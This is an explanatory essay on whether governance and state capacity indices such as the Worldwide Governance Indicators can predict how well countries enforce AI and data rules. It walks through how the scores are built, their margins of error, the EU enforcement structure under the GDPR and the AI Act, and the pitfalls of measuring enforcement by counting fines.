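# Do state capacity indices predict whether countries can enforce AI rules?

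## What are state capacity indices, and what would it mean for them to predict enforcement?

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes or making firms obey rules. A state capacity index is a score that ranks countries on that ability. Most are composite, which means they combine several measurements into a single number. Researchers built them to study economic growth, civil conflict and democracy. Governments and companies now also use them, along with broader governance scores, to guess which countries can enforce rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI).

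Suppose a parliament has just passed a rule that hiring software must pass a test for bias. A company has to decide how much to spend on complying, and a neighbouring government has to decide whether to rely on the country's regulator. Both want to know whether anyone will enforce the rule, but it is too new to have an enforcement record. They can look up the country's governance score for free, and because it is near the top, they assume the country will enforce the rule. They may well be right, but they are using a general opinion of a government to forecast how one office will do one unfamiliar job.

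### What the indices measure

Scholars agree on the core idea of state capacity but on little else. *The State of State Capacity* (Cingolani, 2013) traces how the concept spread from a small set of works in the late 1970s and 1980s into several disciplines, which then used it in increasingly different ways. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) counts at least seven dimensions in Cingolani's review and reduces them to three. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order, defend borders and compel obedience to the law. Administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce, and it depends on competent officials, good records and monitoring. Enforcing an AI rule draws mostly on administrative capacity, but it also requires revenue to pay inspectors and sometimes coercion to enter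 premises.

Hanson and Sigman also insist on separating what a state can do from what it chooses to do. If researchers measure capacity by its effects on society, they will confuse a government that cannot act with one that has decided not to. Their example, taken from Francis Fukuyama, is the United States, whose government takes on a fairly limited range of tasks but is very strong within that range. Separating the two improves the measurement of capacity but limits its use for predicting enforcement, because a government that could police chatbots but prefers not to will correctly receive a high score and still bring no cases.

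Three measures come up repeatedly in this field:

- The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are six yearly scores that the World Bank compiles from 35 sources of perception data for more than 200 economies. Two of them matter most here: government effectiveness, the perceived quality of public services, the civil service and policy implementation, and regulatory quality, the perceived ability to make and apply sound rules that permit private sector development.
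- Hanson and Sigman's own index is a statistical estimate of one hidden quantity, capacity, from 21 indicators such as tax revenue, census frequency and expert ratings of the bureaucracy, for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015.
- V-Dem, a research project on democracy, asks country experts how far public officials respect the law, and publishes the result as a measure of rigorous and impartial public administration.

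These measures mostly agree. Hanson and Sigman's index correlates at 0.91 with government effectiveness and 0.86 with regulatory quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of that agreement comes from shared data. Hanson and Sigman left the WGI out of their model because the two draw on overlapping sources, and the V-Dem rating is one of their 21 indicators. The three are therefore not independent measures of a country's capacity.

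Users also cannot isolate the part of the index that matters for regulation. Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate extractive, coercive and administrative capacity separately, but only the model with a single dimension gave stable results. They conclude that the three kinds of capacity support one another so closely that they are hard to tell apart in the data. Even if that is true of whole states, it is unclear how well the quality of a country's tax office and army predicts the quality of a new AI regulator. The World Bank is also cautious about the WGI, which it recommends as a starting point for broad comparisons but considers often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

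### Enforcement as a chain of steps

Enforcement is what an authority does to make regulated parties obey, while compliance is whether they obey, which they may do even without an authority. Enforcement has several steps, and each depends on the one before it. The examples below come from two EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

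1. Legal power. A law has to forbid the conduct and entitle somebody to act. The GDPR's *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers* gives every national data protection authority the same list: it may demand information, carry out audits, enter premises, ban data processing and impose fines.
2. An authority that exists. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify them. The deadline was 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states out of 27 that had named both.
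3. Detection. Somebody has to notice the breach. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as essential to this.
4. Investigation. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. They also need people who can read them.
5. Decision. The authority has to reach a finding, usually after hearing the firm. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, must send a firm its preliminary findings before it rules that an AI system breaks the Act.
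6. Sanction. The authority fines the firm, orders a change or takes the product off the market.
7. Survival in court. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the AI Office imposes on the operator of an AI system.
8. Collection or correction. The firm pays, or fixes the system. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover until it complies. The Office loses the power to enforce its decision after five years.

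A hypothetical case shows how the steps of enforcement depend on one another. A firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down people over fifty. A rejected applicant complains to the national authority, which has a clear legal mandate and excellent lawyers. The authority asks for test records, and the firm sends forty thousand pages of logs that nobody at the authority can interpret. After three years the case lapses without a decision, so there is no fine for a court to uphold or the authority to collect, and the software goes on ranking people as before. If the authority had hired an engineer to interpret the logs, it might have proved the breach and fined the firm. But a judge could still have annulled the fine if the authority had not let the firm respond to the evidence.

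A broad index combines many qualities into one figure, so it can hide the lack of a single skill, which can be enough to stop a case. If each of the eight steps has a probability of success, given that the step before it succeeded, then the share of cases that reach the end is the product of the eight probabilities. A country with 0.84 at every step finishes about 25% of its cases. A country with 0.95 at seven steps and 0.10 at investigation finishes about 7%. An index that averaged the steps would give both countries a score of about 0.84. These numbers are made up, and real steps are not this tidy.

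Some evidence suggests that legal power, at least, has little to do with general effectiveness. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of misinformation laws around the world, scored countries on their formal powers and found almost no correlation with government effectiveness (about -0.03) and a weak negative one with the rule of law (about -0.26). Misinformation may be a special case, since some governments want such powers to control speech. Still, in that field, it would have been a mistake to take a long list of powers as a sign of a capable regulator, or the reverse.

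### Who enforces the GDPR and the AI Act

National authorities enforce the GDPR, but a country's own authority often does not take the lead. It handles purely local matters, but when a firm processes data across borders, the one-stop-shop rule gives the lead to the authority of the country where the firm has its main EU establishment. The European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2020) describes the procedure. The lead authority investigates and circulates a draft decision, and the other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board, the EU body in which the national authorities coordinate. The Board has a month, or two in a complex case, to rule by a two-thirds majority; after that, a simple majority is enough. Its ruling binds the authorities, and the lead authority then issues the final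 decision to the firm, normally within another month. Critics have complained of delays despite these deadlines. The EU has since adopted a regulation with procedural deadlines, but the law firm Matheson notes that it covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

So a country's GDPR record depends partly on where companies have their European headquarters. A small state with many of them will lead cases that a larger and equally capable neighbour cannot. The neighbour may still change the result by objecting. Anyone who compares fines with governance scores has to account for this before drawing conclusions from how well they match.

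The AI Act splits enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities, depending on the kind of AI and who made it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model. Only the Commission enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many purposes. According to the Future of Life Institute, its powers over them began on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that people use. However, *Article 75*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, puts the AI Office in charge of two groups of systems: those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. Within these groups, national authorities still supervise certain fields, including the administration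 of justice and AI in regulated products. They also still supervise deployers, the organisations that use a system, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

If an AI company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the chatbot to sift job applications. No country's governance score measures the AI Office's capacity. National capacity still matters when a firm obstructs an on-site inspection, because the national authority then has to help the Office get in, with the police if necessary, and a national judge has to give permission where national law requires it.

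### Three things "predict" can mean

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that wasn't used to build the score. This condition matters when a score relies on people's perceptions. If experts rate a country's regulators highly because they have read about its record fines, a correlation between the rating and the fines shows mainly that the experts already knew about the fines.

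The claim that governance scores predict enforcement can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The weakest version is that countries with high governance scores also tend to rank high on enforcement. That correlation would be useful to someone who needs a rough guess and has no other information.

A more demanding claim is that the scores add information beyond national income. Rich countries tend to have effective governments, and they can also afford regulators. Hanson and Sigman's index correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person. If income forecasts enforcement just as well, the governance score is an elaborate way of looking up how rich a country is. The usual check is a partial correlation, which removes the part of the match that income explains:

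$$r_{SE \cdot Y} = \frac{r_{SE} - r_{SY}\,r_{EY}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SY}^2)(1 - r_{EY}^2)}}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $E$ is enforcement and $Y$ is income. Suppose the score and income each correlate with enforcement at 0.5, and with each other at 0.79. Controlling for income then reduces the correlation between the score and enforcement from 0.5 to about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance in a sample of 27 EU countries.

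General capacity scores can predict some outcomes. Hanson and Sigman used an experiment in which other researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the post office would return them. About 60% came back. With income held constant, a country one point higher on the capacity index, roughly one standard deviation, returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters. Income itself made no detectable difference. This is a good test because it measures what officials did rather than what people thought of them. But returning letters is routine work for a large and very old bureaucracy, whereas auditing hiring algorithms is new work with no established routine.

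People deciding about AI need to know whether today's scores forecast the enforcement of rules that do not yet exist. Hanson and Sigman come closest to testing this when they use capacity in 1960, or the earliest year available, to predict outcomes in 2010. A country that scored one point higher at the start had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 in 2010, after controlling for its initial income, its level of democracy and its tax revenue. That is impressive, but nobody could have made the forecast in 1960, because the figures for democracy and taxes are averages over the following decades and the statistical model behind the 1960 score used data up to 2015. Infant mortality was also a familiar problem that ministries were already working on in 1960.

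The WGI has the same problem. In 2025 the World Bank revised its method and recalculated every score back to 1996, so the 2017 score a researcher downloads today may differ from the one a company could have consulted before the GDPR applied. A strict test would use scores as published at the time and compare them with later enforcement. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems allow such a test. EU lawmakers postponed them, partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities, and the earliest will now apply on 2 December 2027. Researchers can use the scores to rank the 27 countries before then.

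## How is a government effectiveness score made, and how exact is it?

A government effectiveness score is a weighted average of opinions. The World Bank team that compiles the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) takes ratings and survey answers that various organisations have gathered, sorts them into six dimensions of governance, puts them on a common scale and averages them. The team publishes a margin of error with every score. Users often ignore it, although it sometimes spans thirty places in the world ranking.

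### From questionnaires to a score

The team first screens its sources against six criteria, set out in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A source has to measure perceptions of governance, use original data, cover several countries, appear regularly, have documented methods and come from someone other than a single national government. Thirty-five sources qualify: 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 sets of expert ratings. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index doesn't qualify, because it compiles other people's ratings.

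The first criterion matters most for enforcement because it excludes records of what officials did, even an accurate count of the inspections a regulator completed. Jiang and colleagues defend the focus on perceptions by arguing that firms and citizens act on what they believe about a government, that bribery leaves no written record, and that a government can game a checklist of laws more easily than it can game the opinions of outsiders. These are good reasons to measure corruption through perceptions, but they are weaker for enforcement, which leaves extensive written records.

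Next, the team assigns more than 400 questions to the six dimensions. For example, a rating of the bureaucracy goes to government effectiveness, and a question about having to pay bribes goes to control of corruption. The team then rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1, so an answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. Within each dimension, the team averages all the questions from one source, so that a source with twenty questions counts no more than a source with one. If a survey skips a year, the team reuses the last answers, so a score for 2024 can contain opinions that are several years old.

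The last step is the average itself. The team uses a statistical method called an unobserved components model, which treats every source as an imperfect signal of something nobody can observe directly:

$$y = a + b(g + e)$$

Here $y$ is a source's rating of a country, $g$ is the country's true level of governance, and $e$ is the source's error. The numbers $a$ and $b$ convert between units, because some sources use their whole scale and others bunch their ratings near the top. The team assumes that true governance follows a bell curve across countries, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors of different sources are unrelated.

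This second assumption determines the weights. If two raters make unrelated mistakes, their ratings can agree only because both reflect the true level of governance. A source that agrees closely with the others must then have small errors, and it deserves more weight. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the error variance of source $k$, its weight is:

$$w_k = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose sources A and B correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.63 with source C. Those correlations imply an error variance of 0.25 for A and B and of 1 for C. The formula gives A and B a weight of 0.4 each and C a weight of 0.1. If the three sources, in common units, rate a country at 1.5, 1.3 and 0.2, the country scores 1.14. The weights add to 0.9 because the remaining 0.1 goes to the world average, which is zero in this example. This pulls countries with few or unreliable sources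 towards that average.

But raters can agree for reasons other than accuracy. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) give the extreme case of a source that copies another. The two would agree perfectly and earn a large weight, though they should count as one source. Kaufmann and Kraay, who helped create the WGI, looked for signs of such influence among four commercial firms that rate country risk. If the firms influenced one another, their ratings should agree more with one another than with surveys of company managers. On five of the WGI's six dimensions the ratings did not, and agreement among the firms did not grow over time. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Managers and risk analysts may also read the same business press and share its mistakes, which this comparison would miss.

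The exact weights matter little. Jiang and colleagues found that a version with equal weights correlated at 0.97 or more with the official scores for 2024, and that leaving out any one source gave correlations of 0.96 or more. Many of the sources would therefore have to share an error for it to seriously distort the scores.

### What changed in December 2025

The World Bank revised the method in December 2025. It added three household surveys (the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer) and dropped three other sources, two of them because a single national government produced them. It removed 27 political questions from the dimensions for voice and accountability and for political stability. It also now allows a question to count towards two dimensions.

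Under the old method, the team set the world average to zero every year, so a country could rise only by overtaking others. The average can now change, and the team makes years comparable by holding each source's conversion numbers and error variance constant across years. The revised figures show that average government effectiveness rose until about 2016 and fell slightly after 2020.

The team also added a scale from 0 to 100, which it calls absolute. It imagines a country with the top mark from every globally representative source and another with the bottom mark from each, and places real countries between the two:

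$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{g - g_{\text{worst}}}{g_{\text{best}} - g_{\text{worst}}}$$

The world average for government effectiveness is in the low to mid 50s. Despite the scale's name, a score of 100 would mean that all of these raters gave the country full marks, not that the state could carry out any decision it makes. The conversion from the older scale, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, is linear and adds no information, so two countries that were hard to tell apart before are just as hard to tell apart now.

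### What goes into regulatory quality

Regulatory quality sounds like the dimension closest to AI enforcement. However, most of its questions ask how easy the state makes life for business. The World Bank's *Regulatory Quality (RQ)* lists them all. The globally representative sources contribute 27 questions:

- The Economist Intelligence Unit rates discriminatory tariffs and taxes, red tape, protectionism, price controls, intellectual property and unfair competition.
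- The World Economic Forum asks executives about the burden of regulation, the ease of complying with it, the courts, property rights, intellectual property and trade barriers other than tariffs.
- The Heritage Foundation rates investment freedom and financial freedom.
- The PRS Group, a risk-rating firm, rates payment delays and investors' ability to take their money home.
- The World Bank's own surveys ask firms how much of their managers' time goes on regulations, and whether tax administration, customs and labour rules get in their way.
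- S&P Global rates unstable policy, the burden of regulation and inconsistent taxes.
- The World Justice Project rates regulatory enforcement.

Only the World Justice Project's rating directly covers enforcement in general. It counts for more than its share of the 27 questions, because each source contributes a single averaged figure, and Jiang and colleagues list the project among the sources with larger weights in several dimensions. The regional and specialised sources add a few relevant questions, such as whether competition law prevents unfair competition and whether African companies that break procurement rules lose the right to bid again. No question on the list mentions data protection, AI or any other area of technology supervision.

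Some of the questions could count against an active regulator. If a new authority made employers test their hiring software for bias and keep records of the results, managers would report spending more time on regulations, and some would say that labour rules hinder their business. Both answers would lower the country's regulatory quality score, even though the state had just shown that it could enforce a rule. The effect would probably be small, since AI rules are a small part of what firms deal with.

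Government effectiveness is a better match for the ability to carry out decisions because it is more about how well officials work and less about how much regulation burdens firms.

### How exact the scores are

The uncertainty of a score depends on how many sources cover the country and how reliable they are. Its standard error, the usual measure of that uncertainty, is:

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}}$$

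If every source had an error variance of one third, the standard error would be 0.50 for a country with one source, 0.25 for a country with five and 0.19 for a country with nine. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nine is about the typical number of sources per country in recent years.

Standard errors vary considerably between countries. Trading Economics, a website that republishes World Bank data, lists the 2023 standard errors for government effectiveness as 0.208 in *Mali*, 0.258 in *South Korea* and 0.397 in *Solomon Islands*. Mali's score is more exact than South Korea's, probably because development banks rate the poorer countries that borrow from them on special terms, and some of those ratings carry large weights. Rich countries, including most of the EU, do not get these ratings.

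South Korea's standard error also makes its rank uncertain. In HistorySaid's *OECD*, a table of government effectiveness labelled 2025, South Korea is 20th in the world with a score of 1.41, and Germany is 35th with 1.06. The World Bank reports 90% intervals, which extend 1.64 standard errors on either side of the score, so South Korea's runs from 0.99 to 1.83. That range includes the scores of Germany, Ireland (7th with 1.77) and France (36th with 1.05), so each of their intervals must overlap South Korea's, whatever their own standard errors are.

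The standard error in this example is from 2023 and was calculated with the old method, so the range is approximate. The conclusion would change only if the error were much smaller. If both countries had the same standard error, it would have to be below about 0.11, less than half of South Korea's figure, for their intervals not to overlap.

The World Bank's rule of thumb is to treat two countries as indistinguishable when their intervals overlap. This is stricter than the usual significance test at the 5% level. With equal standard errors, two intervals separate only when the scores are about 3.3 standard errors apart, which corresponds to a test at the 2% level. A difference that fails the test still carries some information. If Germany's standard error is also 0.258, there is about an 83% chance that South Korea's true level is higher than Germany's, provided the model's assumptions hold.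 That makes South Korea the better bet, but it is too uncertain to justify a policy that treats 20th place differently from 35th.

The scores distinguish countries better when the whole world is included. Jiang and colleagues report that more than 60% of all country pairs in 2024 had intervals that did not overlap. Many of those pairs combine a working state with one that barely functions, so they are easier to tell apart than the EU countries a company might be choosing between.

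The scores are also slow to show change. Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2% of one-year changes, and 7% of ten-year changes, were large enough that the intervals for the two years didn't overlap. If a government sets up an excellent AI regulator this year, next year's score probably won't show it. The score will also give little warning if the government later severely underfunds that regulator.

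### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Standard errors show how far the sources disagree, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all the sources share. Most academic criticism of the WGI is about such mistakes.

Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, argue that businesspeople, especially foreign ones, have too much influence on the indicators. Executives tend to like low taxes and light regulation, while the public also needs taxes to fund services and rules to protect people. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), in *Growth and Governance*, reply that the WGI also draw on households, charities and public bodies, and that these groups largely agree with business. On government effectiveness, the World Economic Forum's survey of executives correlated at about 0.7 with a survey of ordinary people across 23 African countries. It correlated at only 0.43 with one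 of the other surveys of firms. If executives shared a view that differed from the public's, the correlation between the two business surveys should have been higher.

That is decent evidence against a crude version of the charge. It is weaker evidence about government effectiveness today, because the mix of sources differs from one dimension to another. According to the counts in Jiang and colleagues, commercial data providers supplied about 40% of the observations behind government effectiveness, and expert ratings from non-governmental organisations only about 10%. These are shares of observations, not weights. Executives and households may also agree that public services work in one country and not in another, yet disagree about whether a strict regulator is a good thing. A worldwide correlation mostly reflects their judgements about whether services work.

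Kurtz and Schrank also point out that the WGI's rule of law score covers the police, the courts and contracts, but leaves out or plays down financial supervisors, environmental monitors and the inspectorates that enforce tax, labour, food, drug and safety law. This point matters more for AI, because an AI regulator is the same kind of agency. The World Justice Project's rating of regulatory enforcement fills some of the gap, but it is only one of many sources for the WGI's regulatory quality score.

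The second dispute is about halo effects, in which a good impression of one thing, such as a booming economy, improves people's opinion of something else, such as the civil service. Kurtz and Schrank found that countries that had grown quickly over the previous two years received better scores for government effectiveness, even after controlling for income, education and population. Kaufmann and colleagues reran the analysis for all six dimensions in seven years, and at first recent growth had a significant positive link with the score in 32 of 42 regressions. They then measured income in logarithms, as is standard, and replaced the education variable with school enrolment, which let them include about 150 countries rather than 100. After these changes, only six of the 42 results were still significantly positive, and seven were significantly negative.

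They also calculated that, if Kurtz and Schrank were right, the effect would explain between 1.6% and 5.6% of the variation in government effectiveness scores between countries. So a recent boom seems to raise scores only slightly. It is harder to rule out that decades of prosperity raise them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that countries with more growth over the previous 20 years had better scores, which they attribute to good government making countries richer. They support this by showing the same pattern for a separate measure of civil service professionalism, but that measure covers only 35 countries.

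Other critics doubt that the six scores measure six different things. Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, tested this statistically and concluded that the scores appear to measure a single broad concept. Kaufmann and Kraay reply that the dimensions are separate ideas that tend to occur together, since accountable governments tend to be less corrupt and effective governments tend to regulate better. The 2025 advisory committee of outside and World Bank experts also endorsed keeping all six. But the revision has made the dispute harder to settle because it lets one question count towards two dimensions, which, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, automatically raises the correlation between them. If regulatory quality predicts fines but government effectiveness does not, researchers should therefore be cautious about reading anything into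 the difference.

*What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (Thomas 2010) argues that the creators of the WGI never showed that the scores measure the concepts in their names. Kurtz and Schrank give the example of Italy, whose rule of law score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, below Tunisia (0.38) and Jordan (0.45). The WGI's creators changed their definition of the rule of law more than once during that decade, so Kurtz and Schrank ask whether the fall reflects a change in Italy or in the definition.

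Part of this example is weaker than it looks, because Italy's standard error in 2006 was 0.14, so its interval ran from 0.14 to 0.60 and included both Tunisia and Jordan. Under the World Bank's own rule, readers should have ignored that part of the ranking. The fall of 0.60 over ten years is harder to attribute to measurement error. In a published response to Thomas, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi objected that she had offered no evidence that the scores mislead anyone in practice. Kaufmann and Kraay accept that defining the dimensions and sorting the questions involves judgement, and they point out that users can download the data and regroup the questions themselves. That is a fair answer for a specialist who has the time, but it doesn't help a company that looks up one number.

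### Do other measures give the same answer?

Hanson and Sigman's capacity index and V-Dem's rating of public administration are alternatives to the WGI, but each has drawbacks for this purpose. Hanson and Sigman's index depends less on opinion because some of its indicators are facts, such as tax revenue. But it ends three years before the GDPR applied, so it can help explain recent enforcement only if capacity changes slowly.

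V-Dem's measure has the clearest meaning of the three because it comes from a single question about how officials apply the law. That question does not cover staff, money or technical skill, so a scrupulously fair AI regulator would deserve a high rating even if it had only two employees and could not audit anyone.

Vaccaro (2023), in *Measures of State Capacity*, compared the measures that researchers use most and found that they correlate strongly but are not interchangeable. Replacing one with another can change a study's result. Hanson and Sigman's index correlates at 0.91 with government effectiveness across the whole world, where countries differ enormously. In a group of countries that vary only half as much, the correlation would be about 0.74 if the two measures disagreed as much as before. Statisticians call this weakening range restriction. The choice of measure therefore matters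 most when the countries are similar, as many EU members are, so a study of enforcement in Europe should try several measures and report whether they lead to different conclusions.

All these measures are limited because they give a single figure for a whole country. *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (Gingerich, 2013) used a survey of public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile to compare agencies within each country. It found that agencies under the same government can differ greatly, so the national average may not describe any of them.

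The margin of error shows only how uncertain the average is, not how far individual agencies are from it. Suppose a country has an excellent tax office that deserves a 2, a health ministry that deserves a 1 and a new AI regulator that deserves a −1.5. The average is 0.5. Twenty more expert ratings of the whole government might establish that 0.5 almost exactly, but a company supervised by the AI regulator would still be wrong to rely on it. The company would learn more from that regulator's own budget, staff and cases.

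## How can enforcement be measured?

No official score for enforcement exists, so anyone testing whether governance scores predict it must choose a measure. Researchers and journalists usually count fines, because many authorities publish them. They could also count inspections or reports of data breaches, or check whether firms obey the rules. A country can look strict on one measure and inactive on another. Most of the evidence comes from the GDPR, because authorities have enforced it for eight years.

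### The number and value of fines

The number of fines shows how often an authority penalizes violations, but it gives a €500 fine for a badly placed shop camera the same weight as the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023. It also leaves out what authorities achieve without fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), a law firm's yearly tally for 31 European countries, describes two such cases. In 2023 Austria's authority found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had broken the GDPR and ordered it to delete data, but did not fine it. In 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train a language model on users' public posts. The authority made recommendations and says Meta introduced significant safeguards as a result.

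Adding up the value of fines accounts for their size, but a few cases make up most of the total. The ten largest fines in DLA Piper's tally come to about €4.6 billion, or 64% of the €7.1 billion that all 31 countries had imposed by January 2026. Nine of the ten were against big technology companies, so the one-stop-shop rule strongly influences which countries rank highest.

Yearly totals are even less stable. According to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, the Irish authority completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed fines of just over €530 million. Nearly all of that was one €530 million fine on TikTok in April. If the decision had come nine months later, Ireland's 2025 total would have been under €1 million, although its staff would have done almost the same work.

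A country may also get credit for a fine it issued under pressure from elsewhere. Noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, says its two biggest GDPR cases against Meta had to go through the European Data Protection Board before Ireland imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion.

### Fines per complaint

Dividing fines by complaints seems fairer because it accounts for an authority's workload. The best-known figure of this kind comes from noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). Noyb used the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 to calculate the share of cases, including both complaints and authorities' own investigations, that led to a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. The Netherlands had the lowest at 0.03%, and France, Poland, Finland, Sweden and Ireland were all below 0.3%.

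The 1.3% figure is good evidence that fines are rare, but it doesn't show that authorities ignore the other cases. Some complaints are unfounded, and others end with the firm fixing the problem. Several complaints about one firm may lead to a single fine. Authorities had little time to decide cases from 2023 before the count ended, which lowers the rate if caseloads are growing. It is also unclear whether noyb pooled all the cases or averaged the national rates, which would give Slovakia as much weight as Germany.

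Noyb wants more fines, and its presentation of the statistics reflects this. In 2022, Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, which noyb contrasts with 3.7 million Spanish speeding tickets. But speed cameras record offences and number plates automatically, and nobody knows what share of speeding drivers got a ticket. Noyb also says that little would be left of Ireland's fines without noyb's two Meta cases. By noyb's yearly average, Ireland imposed about €2.9 billion over the six years, and roughly €1.3 billion of that would remain. The underlying statistics are still useful because they come from the Board.

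Complaint counts are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how many people know their rights and how easy it is to complain. France's authority reported 64% more complaints in 2019 than in 2018 and concluded that citizens had embraced the GDPR. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, points out that such a rise need not mean much if few people complained before. In Ireland, new cases from individuals rose by 45% in 2025. If an authority's fines stayed constant while complaints rose that much, fines per complaint would fall by 31%, even though the authority was no less strict.

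Cross-border cases further distort the ratio of fines to complaints. A complaint may arrive in one country and lead to a fine in another, which lowers the first country's ratio and raises the second's. An authority can also issue a fine without receiving a complaint. Germany's federal authority fined a telecommunications company €45 million in 2025 after an investigation that began without a complaint or a reported breach.

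### Why a low count is ambiguous

An authority may issue few fines because it rarely catches anyone, or because most firms obey. A simple formula shows why the count cannot separate these explanations:

$$F = N \times v \times p$$

Here $F$ is the number of fines, $N$ the number of firms, $v$ the share of firms that break the rule, and $p$ the chance that a firm that breaks it gets a fine. Enforcement strength is closest to $p$, but the public sees only $F$. Take three invented countries:

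| Country | Firms | Share that break the rule | Chance of a fine for those firms | Fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10,000 | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| B | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 20 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |

Countries A and B issue the same number of fines, but a firm that breaks the rule is ten times as likely to be fined in B. Country C has the strictest authority and issues the fewest fines. If C also had the best government effectiveness score, a researcher who compared scores with fines might conclude that good government leads to weak enforcement.

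This pattern is plausible because $v$ probably depends on $p$. Firms that expect to be caught are more careful, so a stricter authority may have fewer violations to punish. In a survey by noyb, 61.5% of data protection professionals said that fines against other organisations would influence their own company's compliance. These are opinions about what would happen, but they fit the idea that fines also deter firms that aren't fined. The number of fines might therefore rise at first and later fall as an authority becomes stricter.

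For Europe as a whole, near-universal compliance is unlikely to explain why authorities fine so few firms. In noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), 74% of more than 1,000 data protection professionals working in European companies said an authority would find relevant violations at an average company. People who answer a privacy group's survey may be unusually critical, and "relevant" can cover minor faults, but such a large majority is still hard to reconcile with near-universal compliance. The survey can't be used to correct a ranking of countries, because that would require a separate estimate of $v$ for each one.

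A low count can also reflect a regulator's policy. DLA Piper describes the approach of the United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner, as "less is best", with security failures as the main exception. In November 2025, more than seventy civil liberties groups, academics and privacy advocates asked a parliamentary committee to investigate what they called a collapse in enforcement. The Commissioner may be able to impose more fines but prefer not to, and a capacity score would not show that preference.

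### How the published figures mislead

Even a researcher who only wants to compare fines will find that countries record them differently. DLA Piper's notes list several traps:

- In Denmark the authority only recommends a fine, and the courts decide the amount. The Danish total therefore reflects the decisions of judges as well as the regulator's work.
- French figures mix GDPR fines with fines under other rules, such as the e-privacy law that covers cookies, so the French total may be too high.
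- Germany doesn't publish all its fines, so its total is probably too low.
- DLA Piper removes fines that firms have successfully appealed, so a country's total can fall years after the decision.

Appeals can change a country's rank. Luxembourg is third by total value of fines because of one €746 million fine on Amazon, which an administrative court upheld in March 2025. If the court had cancelled the fine, Luxembourg's total would have been about €0.6 million, and it would have ranked 27th out of 31.

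How the compiler treats a pending appeal can matter just as much. DLA Piper leaves out a €3 million Estonian fine that is under appeal and that the authority has not yet enforced. Estonia's other fines total about €10,000, which puts it last, but it would be 20th with the missing fine. The Irish total, by contrast, includes billions of euros that firms have not paid.

It can also be hard to assign a fine to a year. The Dutch authority fined a credit reference agency in December 2023 without disclosing the amount. The agency objected, and in 2025 the authority fined it €2.7 million. One researcher might count the case in 2023 and another in 2025, and anyone adding up Dutch fines in early 2024 would have had to leave the amount out.

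Better records would make enforcement easier to measure, but collecting them takes work. *Workload and procedures used by European data protection authorities* found no existing survey on the subject, so a new one had to be designed. One of the researchers, who worked at Croatia's authority, sent it to her counterparts in June 2020. Data collection lasted until July 2021, and authorities that did not reply received up to four reminders.

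### Fines imposed and fines collected

Clearview AI, which Austria ordered to delete data, shows how little a fine may achieve. The American firm collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. According to noyb, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined it about €100 million in total, and several authorities imposed bans. Clearview did not challenge these decisions in court, and noyb says in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) that the company has ignored them and has not paid. The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU.

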